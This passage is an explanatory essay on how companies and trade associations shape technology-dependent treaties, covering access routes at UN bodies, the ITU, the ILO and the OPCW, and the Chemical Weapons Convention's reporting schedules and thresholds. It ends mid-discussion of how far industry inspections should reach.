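# Industry participation in drafting technology-dependent treaties

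## Why treaty negotiators need firms, and what firms want in return

Private companies and their trade associations take part when states prepare, negotiate and carry out treaties. They cannot sign treaties or vote on them, because only states and international organisations can conclude treaties (United Nations, *Treaty Reference Guide*, 1999). *The Business of Treaties* (Durkee, 2016) describes how business groups helped to design, negotiate and implement agreements on aircraft and sea cargo, and finds no international law that regulates this work. American lobbyists must file disclosures at home, but no equivalent rule applies to treaty talks.

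Firms matter most to technology-dependent treaties, whose rules nobody can write or check without detailed knowledge of a technology that is largely in private hands. *Persuasion Treaties* (Durkee, 2013) describes a wider class that includes them, in which states promise to change the behaviour of private parties as well as their own. A state can scrap its own missiles, but if it promises that no factory on its territory will make a certain chemical, it depends on the factories to comply.

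Thiodiglycol is a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink and textile printing dyes. It is also one chemical step from sulfur mustard, a blistering agent used in the First World War, as the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress, pointed out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). Negotiators who want to eliminate mustard therefore have to decide how to treat a chemical with ordinary commercial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, regulates the solvent without banning it. The *Guide to Schedules* (2018) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency in The Hague that runs the treaty, places thiodiglycol in the second of three lists, as an ingredient for a weapon in the first. Plants that handle more than a metric ton of it in a year must report it. To judge whether one ton is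 the right threshold, a diplomat needs to know how much an ordinary ink or dye works uses, and the people with that knowledge work for the companies.

Thiodiglycol is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate civilian uses and prohibited ones. Reconnaissance satellites are little help with such a substance, because a plant that misuses it may look much like one that does not. The Convention therefore relies on inspections and on declarations, which are reports that a state must file about its relevant facilities, materials or activities. Routine inspections are scheduled or randomly selected checks of declared facilities and involve no accusation. A state that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice. The Office of Technology Assessment expected few challenge inspections at declared chemical plants, since a government was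 unlikely to use one on a site that inspectors could visit anyway. But the chemical companies' main worry about inspections was that any visitor might see confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and other commercial data whose disclosure would help competitors.

### The stages of a treaty

Governments do most of the work on their positions before the delegates meet. Each gives its negotiators a mandate that sets their objectives and the lines they may not cross. The *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook* (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues, 2024) advises governments to include fallback positions as well. A firm can therefore lobby its government, as it would on a domestic issue, over both what the country asks for and what it will settle for. Cavanagh, in *U.S. Business and Global Treaties*, examined six agreements, including the Kyoto climate treaty, the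 Law of the Sea treaty and an agreement on infant formula, and concluded that business lobbying had strongly influenced the American position under every administration. Six cases from one country cannot establish how common such influence is, though they cover very different industries.

The draft may then come from a government, the chair of the talks or the secretariat, which is the treaty body's permanent staff. A firm can offer wording to any of them. Allan and Chasek note in their chapter *Texts* that delegations sometimes argue at length over whose version to start from. As the talks go on, delegates put square brackets around words that at least one state does not accept. Kulovesi and colleagues reproduce a passage from the negotiation of the Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury, in which the import rule covered mercury "[or mercury compounds [listed in Annex B]]". A company that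 sold mercury but no compounds might not have cared about those brackets. For a seller of compounds, the outer brackets left open whether the rule would apply at all, and the inner pair left open whether it would apply to every compound or only to those on a list.

A company cannot itself put brackets around treaty text to mark it as disputed. Even if the treaty body admits it as a non-voting observer, it needs a delegation to speak for it, though one delegation is enough to keep a phrase in dispute. A company can also try to get the verbs softened. "Shall" creates a firm duty and "should" only an expectation, while a phrase such as "as appropriate" lets a government say later that its circumstances kept it from acting. A company has to see the draft to suggest such changes, and drafts are not always public. The drafts of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade treaty, were kept secret during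 the talks. But according to a press report cited in Durkee's *The Business of Treaties*, about 700 "cleared advisers", most of them corporate lobbyists, could read them and suggest changes.

Drafting ends with adoption, the formal act by which the negotiating states settle the form and content of the text. At a special conference, adoption normally requires a two-thirds vote. A firm that still dislikes a clause can now only hope that a friendly government will vote against the whole text or make its vote conditional on the clause's removal. Signature comes next, but for most large treaties it does not yet bind the state to carry the treaty out. A signatory need only refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. At this point, a firm can mainly affect whether and when its government signs.

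A state usually becomes bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, formally consenting after completing its domestic procedures. A firm that didn't get what it wanted in the negotiations can still lobby against ratification. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so little more than a third can block it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, part of the American chemical industry lobbied successfully against ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. Where a treaty allows reservations, a firm may make the smaller request that its state use one to exempt itself from a single provision. Most environmental agreements forbid reservations.

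Ratifications also determine when a treaty takes effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, and the Minamata Convention needed 50. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 parties that together produced an estimated 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Such an emissions threshold makes a large emitter's ratification count for more than a small one's, which presumably gives more influence to the industries that can sway the large emitter's parliament.

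Treaties bind states, not companies, so most states need national legislation to pass the duties on. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention had to settle how to punish violations, reconcile inspections with the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, and prevent company data from being released through freedom-of-information requests. The Office of Technology Assessment predicted in 1993 that American chemical producers would not openly oppose ratification, because the public strongly favoured a ban, but would focus on this legislation and the detailed rules.

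Detailed treaty rules are often written after signature. After states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, a Preparatory Commission of signatories still had to work out the reporting forms and inspection procedures. Few journalists follow such meetings, and the questions are technical, which suits people who know the plants. The rules may also keep changing for decades. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that thin the ozone layer, can tighten some of its limits through "adjustments" that need no ratification, and so can do this without going through parliaments.

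Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, shows what firms could do in this late phase. Makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, had to choose a replacement. DuPont in the United States and Atochem in France expanded production of HCFCs, transitional chemicals that still do some harm to the ozone layer, while developing HFCs, which were thought to do none. The British firm ICI moved more decisively to HFCs and urged its government to favour an early switch. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted to phase out certain transitional chemicals early, but France did not, and neither did the United States, which had earlier been the stricter side. Falkner attributes the split to the companies' product strategies. This explanation does not fit perfectly, since the Italian firm Montedison had made the same choice as DuPont,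 but the American change of position is hard to explain without it.

### What firms hold

Firms know what a plant can make, what it would cost to change, and which measurements would reveal trade secrets. Negotiators need this information but cannot easily check what firms tell them, a problem known as information asymmetry. When a company tells a delegate that a sampling rule would force it to stop a production line, the delegate has few ways to check this. Falkner calls the resulting influence "technological power", because firms shape what negotiators believe to be feasible. In the ozone case, governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find substitutes for CFCs. DuPont committed over $45 million to the search in 1989 alone, and negotiators had to rely on it and its rivals to learn how fast CFCs could be phased out.

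The degree of this dependence varies, and policy affects it. Governments have laboratories, universities employ chemists, and a rival firm may be glad to contradict a doubtful claim. These alternatives work less well where the experts have left public institutions. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, gives the example of artificial intelligence, where by 2022 companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked.

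Firms can also give or withhold cooperation with reporting and inspection. Company staff keep the records from which a state compiles its declaration, and they answer the inspectors' questions. The United States had roughly 20,000 chemical plants in 1993, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that officials would find it difficult even to identify all the smaller firms with duties under the treaty, and that companies might go to court to keep foreign inspectors out. Durkee argues in *Persuasion Treaties* that although a state can punish firms that break the law, its legal control over whether they cooperate is never complete, and that many states will not join a treaty they cannot enforce at home. If so, firms have leverage during the talks without making any threat, because doubt about their later conduct is enough to make a government hesitate. The makers of CFCs could have obstructed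 the Montreal Protocol country by country, as Falkner remarks that firms in other industries have often done. Instead, thirteen of them set up joint programmes to test the safety of the substitutes.

Firms' one asset that requires no technical knowledge is their ability to support or oppose a treaty at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which a government bargains with other states and with its own constituents at the same time. Downie's *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations* summarises this as domestic groups pressing for the policies they like while governments try to build coalitions among them. A large industry is a valuable member of such a coalition. American chemical manufacturers employed about 846,000 people in 1991, and their main trade association represented companies with more than 90% of the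 country's production capacity. Senators who heard from that association that the treaty was workable had one less reason to vote against it.

### What firms want

Most obviously, firms want compliance to cost little. Compliance costs also divide firms, because the same form takes up a larger share of a small company's time. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the Chemical Weapons Convention to add only marginally to the paperwork of large American firms and to weigh proportionately more on small ones. A trade association led by large companies may therefore accept a rule that many smaller firms in its industry would find burdensome.

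Firms with valuable processes want their secrets protected. Inspection teams under the Chemical Weapons Convention include nationals of countries whose companies compete with the inspected one. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that inspections might add only marginally to the risk of industrial espionage, given the many other ways to conduct it, but even a marginal risk to its most valuable process gives a firm reason to lobby. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it designates it so, or if the agency's head judges that its release could do damage. A company cannot designate information as confidential itself and must first persuade its government to do so.

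A firm that has to bear a burden usually wants its competitors to bear it too. IDDRI, a policy research institute in Paris, reports that businesses ask for a "level playing field" internationally and stable policy at home. Some carmakers objected when governments announced a delay to the ban on selling combustion-engine cars, because they had already invested in expectation of the ban. A firm that already faces strict rules at home may favour a treaty because, unlike a national law, it can place the same burden on competitors in other countries.

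Public image can matter a great deal to industries with an ugly past. After the outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in the Vietnam War, mainstream American chemical companies avoided any association with chemical warfare. Their trade association began to support a ban in 1978. By then its members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales, and they wanted to help shape the treaty early rather than receive a finished text they disliked.

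Some firms see a new market. DuPont broke with the other CFC producers in 1986 and backed international limits, and many observers suspected that it hoped to sell the substitutes. *Persuasive innovators for environmental policy* (2023), a study of new wastewater rules for ships in the Baltic Sea, examines a related approach, in which companies with a cleaner technology use it to argue that a stricter rule is possible. Negotiators have to keep in mind both that these companies' evidence may be sound and that they have something to sell.

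Other firms want no treaty, or want it as late as possible. CFC producers and users initially took this position, disputing the science for years before they accepted limits. Atochem opposed the Montreal Protocol until the negotiations ended but was cooperating within months, so a firm's position at one stage is a poor guide to its position at the next.

Any of these motives can lead to capture, in which a regulated industry shifts a rule away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler argued that regulation often serves the regulated. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that an industry has more money and more at stake in a given rule than the scattered public does, and adds that fast innovation and information asymmetry make capture more likely. Capture does not require bribery, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*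 (2026) lists unequal expertise, control of the agenda and the movement of staff between regulator and industry among the usual channels. But a rule that suits a firm may also suit the public, so a firm's satisfaction with the text does not prove capture. For example, in June 1991 chemical associations from several countries asked for random inspections at a much wider range of plants around the world. This would have reduced the share of the burden on their own members, mostly in Western countries, and increased the risk of discovery for any government that planned to make weapons in an ordinary chemical plant.

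## How firms gain access to treaty negotiations

A company needs permission to attend most treaty talks. Treaty bodies differ in who grants that permission and in what the company may do once admitted. States wrote many of the rules with non-governmental organisations in mind. Businesses use them too, usually by sending a trade association, which counts as a non-governmental organisation even if all its members are large companies.

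### Observer status at the United Nations

The general route into UN meetings is consultative status with the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), one of the UN's main bodies. ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996) sets the terms. A committee of member states examines each application and makes a recommendation to the Council. The applicant must be at least two years old and have a democratically adopted constitution, and its members must be able to control its policies, normally by voting. A trade association fits this description well but a single company does not, which helps explain why businesses are mostly represented at the UN by chambers of commerce and federations.

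General status is for organisations with a large international membership and an interest in most of the Council's work. They may observe public meetings, propose agenda items and submit statements of up to 2,000 words, which the UN circulates to member states. More specialised organisations get special status. They may also observe public meetings but cannot propose agenda items, and their statements may be no longer than 500 words in the Council and 1,500 in its commissions.

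An organisation in either group should get most of its funding from its members. If it receives voluntary donations, it must reveal the amounts and the donors to the committee. This rule seems to require more disclosure from a charity with outside donors than from a trade association funded by membership fees. Organisations in both groups must report on their activities every four years, and in a United Nations (2024) report the committee proposed suspending those whose reports were overdue. The Council can also suspend or expel an organisation for politically motivated acts against member states, for links to criminal money, or for making no useful contribution for three years.

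Organisations with consultative status must still ask to attend a treaty conference, but "as a rule" they are admitted. Others apply to the conference secretariat with their accounts, a list of their funding sources and the names of their board members. Member states have 14 days to comment on the applicants, who may reply, and the states' preparatory committee then decides. If the committee doesn't decide within 24 hours of taking up the secretariat's recommendation, the applicant gets interim accreditation. Organisations that are admitted may submit papers, and may speak briefly if the chair and the meeting agree, but their participation "does not entail a negotiating role".

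The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Kyoto and Paris agreements, has its own admissions process. Its guidance for applicants excludes for-profit entities (UNFCCC, 2025), so an oil company can attend only through a non-profit association or as part of another delegation. An association must submit proof of its non-profit status, its latest accounts, and the names of all its donors and other funders over two years. The secretariat keeps the list of funders confidential, so delegates cannot use it to find out who is paying for the advice they receive. The conference of all the parties makes the final decision, and it admits an applicant unless at least a third of the parties present object.

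Almost all admitted organisations then join one of nine constituencies, loose groups of observers with similar interests. The business and industry group, known as BINGO, is one of the two oldest, and UNFCCC (2024) lists the International Chamber of Commerce as its contact point. According to UNFCCC's *Non-governmental organization constituencies* (2022), a constituency can speak in plenary and gets early information about sessions, meetings with officials, invitations to small workshops, and extra badges when space is short. More than 2,900 organisations had been admitted by the end of 2021, so a share in one plenary statement cannot be worth much. A workshop or a meeting with an official gives an association more room to explain a technical point.

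### Membership in the telecommunication and labour agencies

Companies have a stronger position at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies and telecommunication standards, where they can join in their own name as "sector members". Under the *Convention of the International Telecommunication Union*, a company normally needs its own government's approval. Some governments let companies apply to the agency directly. The agency then asks the government to approve, sends a reminder after four months of silence, and treats another four months of silence as consent. A government can also end the membership of a company it has approved, with a year's notice. Foreign governments have little say over a company's membership. The article on admission does not require companies to name their funders or clients.

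According to ITU's *Membership categories*, sector members may submit proposals, comment on drafts, chair the study groups that write technical standards, and take part in the final decision on those standards. Many standards need no formal consultation of governments, but it is required for those with policy or regulatory implications, such as numbering plans and the accounting rules for international traffic, and under an ITU resolution the right to vote is "strictly limited to Member States". However, if a state sends no officials to certain assemblies, which do not adopt treaties, its recognised telecommunication operators may together cast its single vote.

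Companies can attend the conferences that revise the Radio Regulations, the binding treaty on the use of radio frequencies, only as observers and with their government's authorisation. But under the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a separate assembly prepares the technical basis for these conferences, and companies can take part in it as sector members. A satellite company can therefore work for years on the studies that delegates will use, even though it cannot vote at the conference.

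Full membership in the ITU's radio or standards sector costs 31,800 Swiss francs a year, according to the ITU fee list. An associate pays 10,600 francs to join one study group and has no part in its decisions. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2025) calls the fees very high, if not prohibitive, for civil society groups, but they would be negligible for a mobile network operator. Although no rule favours industry, the fees therefore skew membership towards it.

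The International Labour Organization (ILO), which writes treaties on working conditions, is the exception to the rule that business cannot vote on a treaty. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) gives each state two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, each with an individual vote. The government nominates the employers' delegate in agreement with the country's most representative employers' organisations. The conference can refuse an improperly nominated delegate by two-thirds of the votes cast. A government cannot strengthen one side by sending only that side's delegate, because an employers' or workers' delegate who attends without the other may speak but not vote. The constitution does not require delegates to disclose their organisations' funding.

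Adopting a treaty also takes two-thirds of the votes cast. If every state sends a full delegation, employers have a quarter of the votes, so to block a text they would need roughly one in nine of the other delegates to join them. In June 2026 the conference adopted a treaty on work through digital platforms, which covers the use of algorithms to manage workers, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). The opponents included the United States, whose representative objected to prescriptive binding rules in fast-evolving areas of the economy (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers*). With only 8 votes against the treaty, few employers' delegates can have voted to oppose it.

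Employers may have gained more from the ILO drafting process than from the vote. According to an ILO presentation, the committee discussed the text in two rounds, in June 2025 and June 2026. Between the rounds, the ILO sent a draft to governments, employers and workers for comment, then issued a revised version. Observers at climate negotiations have no comparable guaranteed chance to amend a text.

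### Seats on the government's side

A government may also put a company's employee on its own delegation, and no committee has to approve the choice. Other states check a delegation's credentials, but under the ITU's convention, for example, that means checking that the right minister signed them and that they give the delegation the necessary powers. The employee can attend meetings closed to observers and, if the head of the delegation agrees, speak for the country. Normally, only the government that appointed the employee can remove them.

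Companies without observer status have reason to want seats on national delegations, and delegations short of technical staff have reason to offer them. In its statement at the June 2022 climate session, the business constituency asked for wider representation of business from developing countries, "including on national delegations as appropriate" (BINGO, 2022). Until recently, it could be hard to tell who such delegates worked for. In *UN Climate treaty participants required to disclose industry ties* (2023), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory welcomed the first requirement that all participants in the climate talks disclose their affiliation. The requirement made it easier to count fossil fuel delegates, though an affiliation does not show what advice a delegate gave in private.

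Other firms advise their government without travelling to the talks. In the United States, the Trade Act of 1974 provides for industry advisory committees on trade agreements, including one for chemicals, pharmaceuticals and health products. The Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative jointly appoint this committee's members and can remove them. Members with security clearance can comment on secret drafts during the talks, as cleared advisers did for the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The committee also reports on each finished agreement to the President, Congress and the Trade Representative. It has no vote and does not negotiate with foreign delegations. The government vets the members and publishes their names, but their advice on confidential texts stays secret. A chemical company on this committee may learn more about a draft than a non-governmental observer in the conference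 building, and it learns this early enough to influence the American position.

### How a single state can bar an applicant

In some UN talks, admission depends on a non-objection procedure. The list of applicants goes to all member states, and any one of them can exclude an applicant by objecting. The procedure suits security negotiations, where some states would not agree to admit outsiders without such a veto.

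In 2022 the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 150 technology companies including Microsoft, Dell, Meta and Oracle, applied to join a UN working group on how states should behave in cyberspace. The group was discussing norms rather than drafting a treaty. According to the trade publication SC Media, at least one state objected, which excluded the coalition under this rule. Objections in the same round excluded 32 organisations in all, while at least 71 were admitted, most of them non-profit groups and academic institutions. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at a German think tank that was also rejected, told the publication that Russia and Ukraine had made most of the objections. Russia had objected mainly to American and other Western organisations, and Ukraine to organisations based in or aligned with Russia.

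Accredited organisations could speak during the meetings and submit formal comments. Others could speak only afterwards, when many delegates had usually left. The companies protested that they would have to help carry out whatever the group agreed, and that it would be hard to discuss the protection of emergency response teams without the people who do that work. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, pointed out, however, that companies do not represent the will of citizens as governments do, but accepted that an agreement would need companies' support to be effective.

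Both points are fair, but they have little to do with how the veto worked. The rejected organisations included the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an association of specialists who deal with cyberattacks, which Paulus described as having no obvious political bent. A state can object to a useful expert as easily as to a self-interested lobbyist, and here the applicants' nationality seems to have mattered more than their conflicts of interest. The exclusion also applied only to this group, and the Accord took part in the separate UN talks on a cybercrime treaty.

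### Access after a treaty takes effect

Firms may have more regular contact with a treaty body after negotiations end. Since 2015, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, has had a standing arrangement with the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), a worldwide federation of chemical trade associations. The two organisations created it by an exchange of letters, according to OPCW's *Engaging the Chemical Industry Associations* (2024). The OPCW's Director-General, the ICCA's secretary and senior staff from both sides sit on a joint steering committee. Technical staff meet in a separate coordination group, which the chemical traders' association joined in 2020.

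The coordination group met only once in the year to October 2024, but industry had other forms of access. Its representatives sit on the board that advises the OPCW on scientific developments, and they meet national officials every year to discuss matters such as which activities a plant must declare. They can also attend the annual conference of member states if the states agree at each session. The public learns about these contacts from the OPCW rather than from the companies, through the Director-General's yearly report. The 2024 report names the companies that came to the OPCW's safety and security events.

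*ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Dooley's speech to the 2016 conference, shows what industry can do with such access. Dooley, who headed the American Chemistry Council, offered the OPCW technical help with chlorine after its use as a weapon in Syria. Dooley also complained that some of the agency's work on chemical safety implied that the industry was fundamentally unsafe, and asked for a clearer link between that work and the treaty. If the aim was to end such work, it failed, since in 2024 the OPCW was still holding seminars and workshops on chemical safety and security around the world, with speakers from chemical companies.

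### The opposite rule for tobacco

The World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, treats the industry as an opponent to guard against. Article 5.3 requires governments to use the means their national law allows to keep the industry's business interests from influencing how they set and carry out tobacco policies. The WHO's guidelines on the article give the reason by quoting the treaty's preamble, which recognizes the need to be alert to any industry efforts "to undermine or subvert" tobacco control. There were grounds for this suspicion, since an American federal judge found in 2006 that the major cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

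The article does not specify what protection means in practice, so in 2008 the parties adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which cover all branches of government. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and should do so openly. Governments should not partner with the companies or give them preferential treatment, and should avoid conflicts of interest and require companies to disclose information about their activities. Kosovo put much of this into law and also banned donations from the industry, according to the campaign group Corporate Accountability (2015). The Philippine Department of Health issued rules for its own staff.

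The Philippine rules apply to a single department, a common weakness. Fooks et al. (2017) found that governments typically limited such measures to health ministries and did not explicitly cover third parties acting for the industry. Governments also tended to overlook the recommendations on monitoring the industry. A tobacco company that cannot get a meeting at the health ministry may still get one at the finance ministry, or send a business association in its place.

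Tobacco companies object that they are lawful businesses and that governments normally hear the people they regulate. The guidelines allow necessary contact, so this objection is stronger against officials who refuse every meeting than against the rule itself. Some public health researchers worry that a government that distrusts everything tobacco companies submit could miss sound evidence about the companies' e-cigarettes and other products that may be less harmful than cigarettes. Independent laboratories can test some of the companies' claims, though they need time and money. Where a government owns the main cigarette maker, as in China, officials cannot limit their dealings with the industry without setting one part of the state against another.

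It is doubtful whether the rule would work for a technology-dependent treaty. A government can tax cigarettes, ban advertising and require warnings without knowing how a cigarette factory works, whereas chemical weapons inspectors need to know a good deal about chemical plants. But the tobacco treaty also covers what cigarettes contain and emit, which manufacturers know best, and it requires governments to make them disclose this information to the authorities. A government can therefore obtain at least some of an industry's knowledge by law, without offering it a seat in the negotiations in return.

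| Channel | Who admits | What business may do | What it must disclose | Who can exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOSOC status | Council, on a committee's advice | Attend, submit statements, sometimes speak | Voluntary donations and donors | Council |
| Climate convention | Conference of the parties | Attend; speak through its constituency | Funders, in confidence; delegates' affiliation | One third of parties present |
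| ITU sector membership | Usually its own government | Draft and help adopt standards; observe treaty conferences | No funders under the admission article | Usually its own government |
| ILO employers' delegate | Government, with employers' organisations | Speak, amend, vote | No funders under the constitution | Two-thirds of votes cast, for improper nomination |
| National delegation | Government | Whatever the government allows | Varies; affiliation in climate talks | Government |
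| US chemicals committee | Two trade officials | Read and comment on secret drafts | Details for government vetting | The same officials |
| UN cyber working group | All states, by not objecting | Speak, submit comments | Details in its application | Any one state |
| OPCW mechanism | OPCW; states for the annual conference | Advise, meet staff, address the conference | The OPCW reports the contacts | OPCW or the conference |
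| Tobacco, Article 5.3 | Each government, for necessary contact only | Answer regulators | Its activities and product contents | Each government |

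## How the chemical industry helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention's reporting rules

American chemical companies lobbied against the Geneva Protocol of 1925, but their trade association later sent experts to Geneva to help shape the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) began to support a ban in 1978, and in October 1987 its board adopted a formal policy of working for the treaty. The association also set up a work group of senior executives from ten large companies, who met regularly with American officials to discuss the open questions in the talks.

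The 1987 policy had conditions. Bernauer reports in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) that the association urged the American government to press for the protection of confidential data. It opposed any expansion of the checks then planned for civilian plants and argued that no routine inspection system could be foolproof.

### Why the industry changed sides

The Office of Technology Assessment says the shift in 1978 happened because the companies had no weapons business, wanted to shape the treaty early and were concerned about their public image.

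The companies' lack of a weapons business does not explain why they gave years of their executives' time to the details. That lack was also partly their own choice. In the 1980s, some American companies refused to supply ingredients for the US Army's planned "binary" weapons, in which two less toxic chemicals mix to form a nerve agent. Their refusal suggests that reputation mattered a good deal to them. One reason was the protests over Agent Orange, and another was probably the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

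But concern for reputation does not explain the timing well. The companies had had an image problem since the Vietnam War, yet the board adopted its policy only in 1987, after a treaty had become much more likely. In August of that year the Soviet foreign minister accepted short-notice inspections that a suspected state could not refuse, which Western governments had wanted for years. The association's board acted two months later. Bernauer also links the industry's late interest to the sudden speed of the talks after 1986. Companies could ignore the stalled negotiations with little risk, but now they faced the prospect of foreign inspectors applying rules written by diplomats. The companies probably avoided opposing the treaty openly because they were concerned about their image, and worked on it because they feared badly written rules.

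Chemical companies also had something to gain in trade. American export controls restricted their sales to many countries, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought the treaty might eventually loosen those controls for countries that joined. It called this a strong incentive for the industry to support the treaty.

### Canberra and the Geneva forum

The world's chemical associations first jointly supported the treaty at a conference in Canberra in September 1989. The American and Australian governments had announced it that March as a meeting with companies about the trade in ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons. Iraq had already obtained some 500 tons of thiodiglycol in 1983, according to *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (Moss, 2001), and turned it into mustard gas that it later used against Iran and the Kurds. However, many non-aligned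 countries saw export controls as a way to hold back their industries, so the organisers changed the subject to support for the treaty and called the meeting the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons.

About 400 delegates attended the conference, from 66 states and from companies and associations that represented about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe pledged "to work actively with governments to achieve a global ban on chemical weapons". The industry representatives also asked for a treaty that would protect free trade in chemicals and the transfer of technology. Most developing countries wanted the same protections, which also suited companies that sold chemicals and chemical plants abroad. On exports, the conference's original subject, the American association announced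 a voluntary programme in which 175 firms would report suspicious orders to the government. This gave governments some help with the export problem without a fight over new controls.

Industry representatives had been meeting delegates in Geneva since 1987. After Canberra they replaced these informal contacts with a standing forum of the main associations, which met regularly in Geneva during the talks. The associations had advised on how plants should report data, how inspectors should proceed and how to keep company information confidential. Governments and companies also rehearsed inspections at working plants. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American work group, later said that good communication had enabled it "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound.

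The diplomats also had sources outside the industry associations. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012) describes the workshops on chemical weapons that Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, had run since 1974. They included visits to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s. In 1991 Pugwash and a Stockholm peace research institute published a study of how inspectors could check the uses of thiodiglycol, and the study clarified many of the technical problems of inspecting industry. A delegate who doubted an association's claim could therefore ask an outside scientist, although the visits depended on companies being willing to open their plants.

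### What a plant has to report

A company's duties depend on which chemicals it handles and how much of each. The treaty lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules, ordered by how useful they are for weapons and how much ordinary industry needs them.

Schedule 1 lists chemical weapons, such as sulfur mustard, sarin and VX, and the ingredients a state could turn into them in a final step. These chemicals have little or no commercial use. A state may hold no more than one metric ton of them in total, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or the development of defences. In the United States, the schedule affects only a few drug companies that make toxic cancer medicines.

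Schedule 2 covers chemicals with low to moderate commercial use. Besides thiodiglycol, it includes BZ, a hallucinogen with potential as a weapon. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in very large volumes, including phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War, and phosphorus trichloride, which is several chemical steps away from a weapon.

A residual category covers plants that make "discrete organic chemicals", which are, with a few exceptions, identifiable carbon compounds that appear on none of the lists. The treaty includes these plants because some could switch to making something worse, not because the compounds themselves are a concern. The reporting threshold is lower for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the basic building blocks of chemical weapons. Plants that make only pure hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt, which leaves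 out oil refineries.

The thresholds below are annual and in metric units. The duty begins when a plant or site exceeds the figure.

| Class | Example | Must report above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, in medical or research laboratories | Nitrogen mustard | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2, BZ | BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other potential weapons | Amiton, a pesticide | 100 kg | 1 ton |
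| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol | 1 ton | 10 tons |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tons | 200 tons |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tons | 200 tons |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tons | 200 tons |

A laboratory that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must accept inspectors starting at 100 g and may make at most 10 kg a year. The Office of Technology Assessment's summary table wrongly gives 10 kg as the inspection threshold.

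The thresholds for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals apply only to production, so a plastics factory that buys phosgene and uses it up has nothing to declare. The Schedule 2 thresholds also apply to processing and consumption, which extends the duty to declare to the producer's customers.

Suppose a plant makes 40 tons of thiodiglycol in a year. It uses 5 tons in its own dye works and sells 35 tons to ink makers, some of them abroad. Its output is above the 1-ton threshold, so the company must report. It sends its figures to a government office called the national authority, which passes them to the inspectorate in The Hague within 90 days of the end of the year. The report states how much the plant produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. There is also a forecast for the following year.

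Because 40 tons is also above the 10-ton threshold for inspections, the plant will receive an initial inspection. The inspectorate and the government then normally settle the terms of later visits in a written agreement. Inspectors may make up to two routine visits a year, with 48 hours' notice, and stay for up to 96 hours each time. An ink maker that uses 3 tons must file a report but gets no routine inspections, and one that uses 800 kg doesn't have to report either.

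The reports create an inexact paper trail from the producer to the final user. The treaty's designers allowed for errors of a few percentage points. An error of 3% on 40 tons would be 1.2 tons, which is above the threshold at which an ink maker must report. Inspectors cannot rule out diversion of thiodiglycol from the figures alone, but they can use them as a starting point for their visit.

Large American companies already reported a great deal of data to regulators. At one company with some 50,000 employees, about 1,700 people spent most of their time meeting regulators' demands for environmental and statistical data. The treaty still required new data from these companies, because it covered some chemicals that American environmental rules left out and some of its thresholds were lower. Its deadlines were also shorter.

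### The offer to open every capable plant

By the early 1990s the delegates broadly agreed on stricter rules for the more dangerous chemicals, but they disagreed about how far the rules should reach into the rest of the industry. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the negotiating committee called this the most difficult question about industry. Some delegations wanted thorough checks on a few plants, and others wanted light checks on many. A third group wanted the rules to cover only plants that made chemicals on the schedules.

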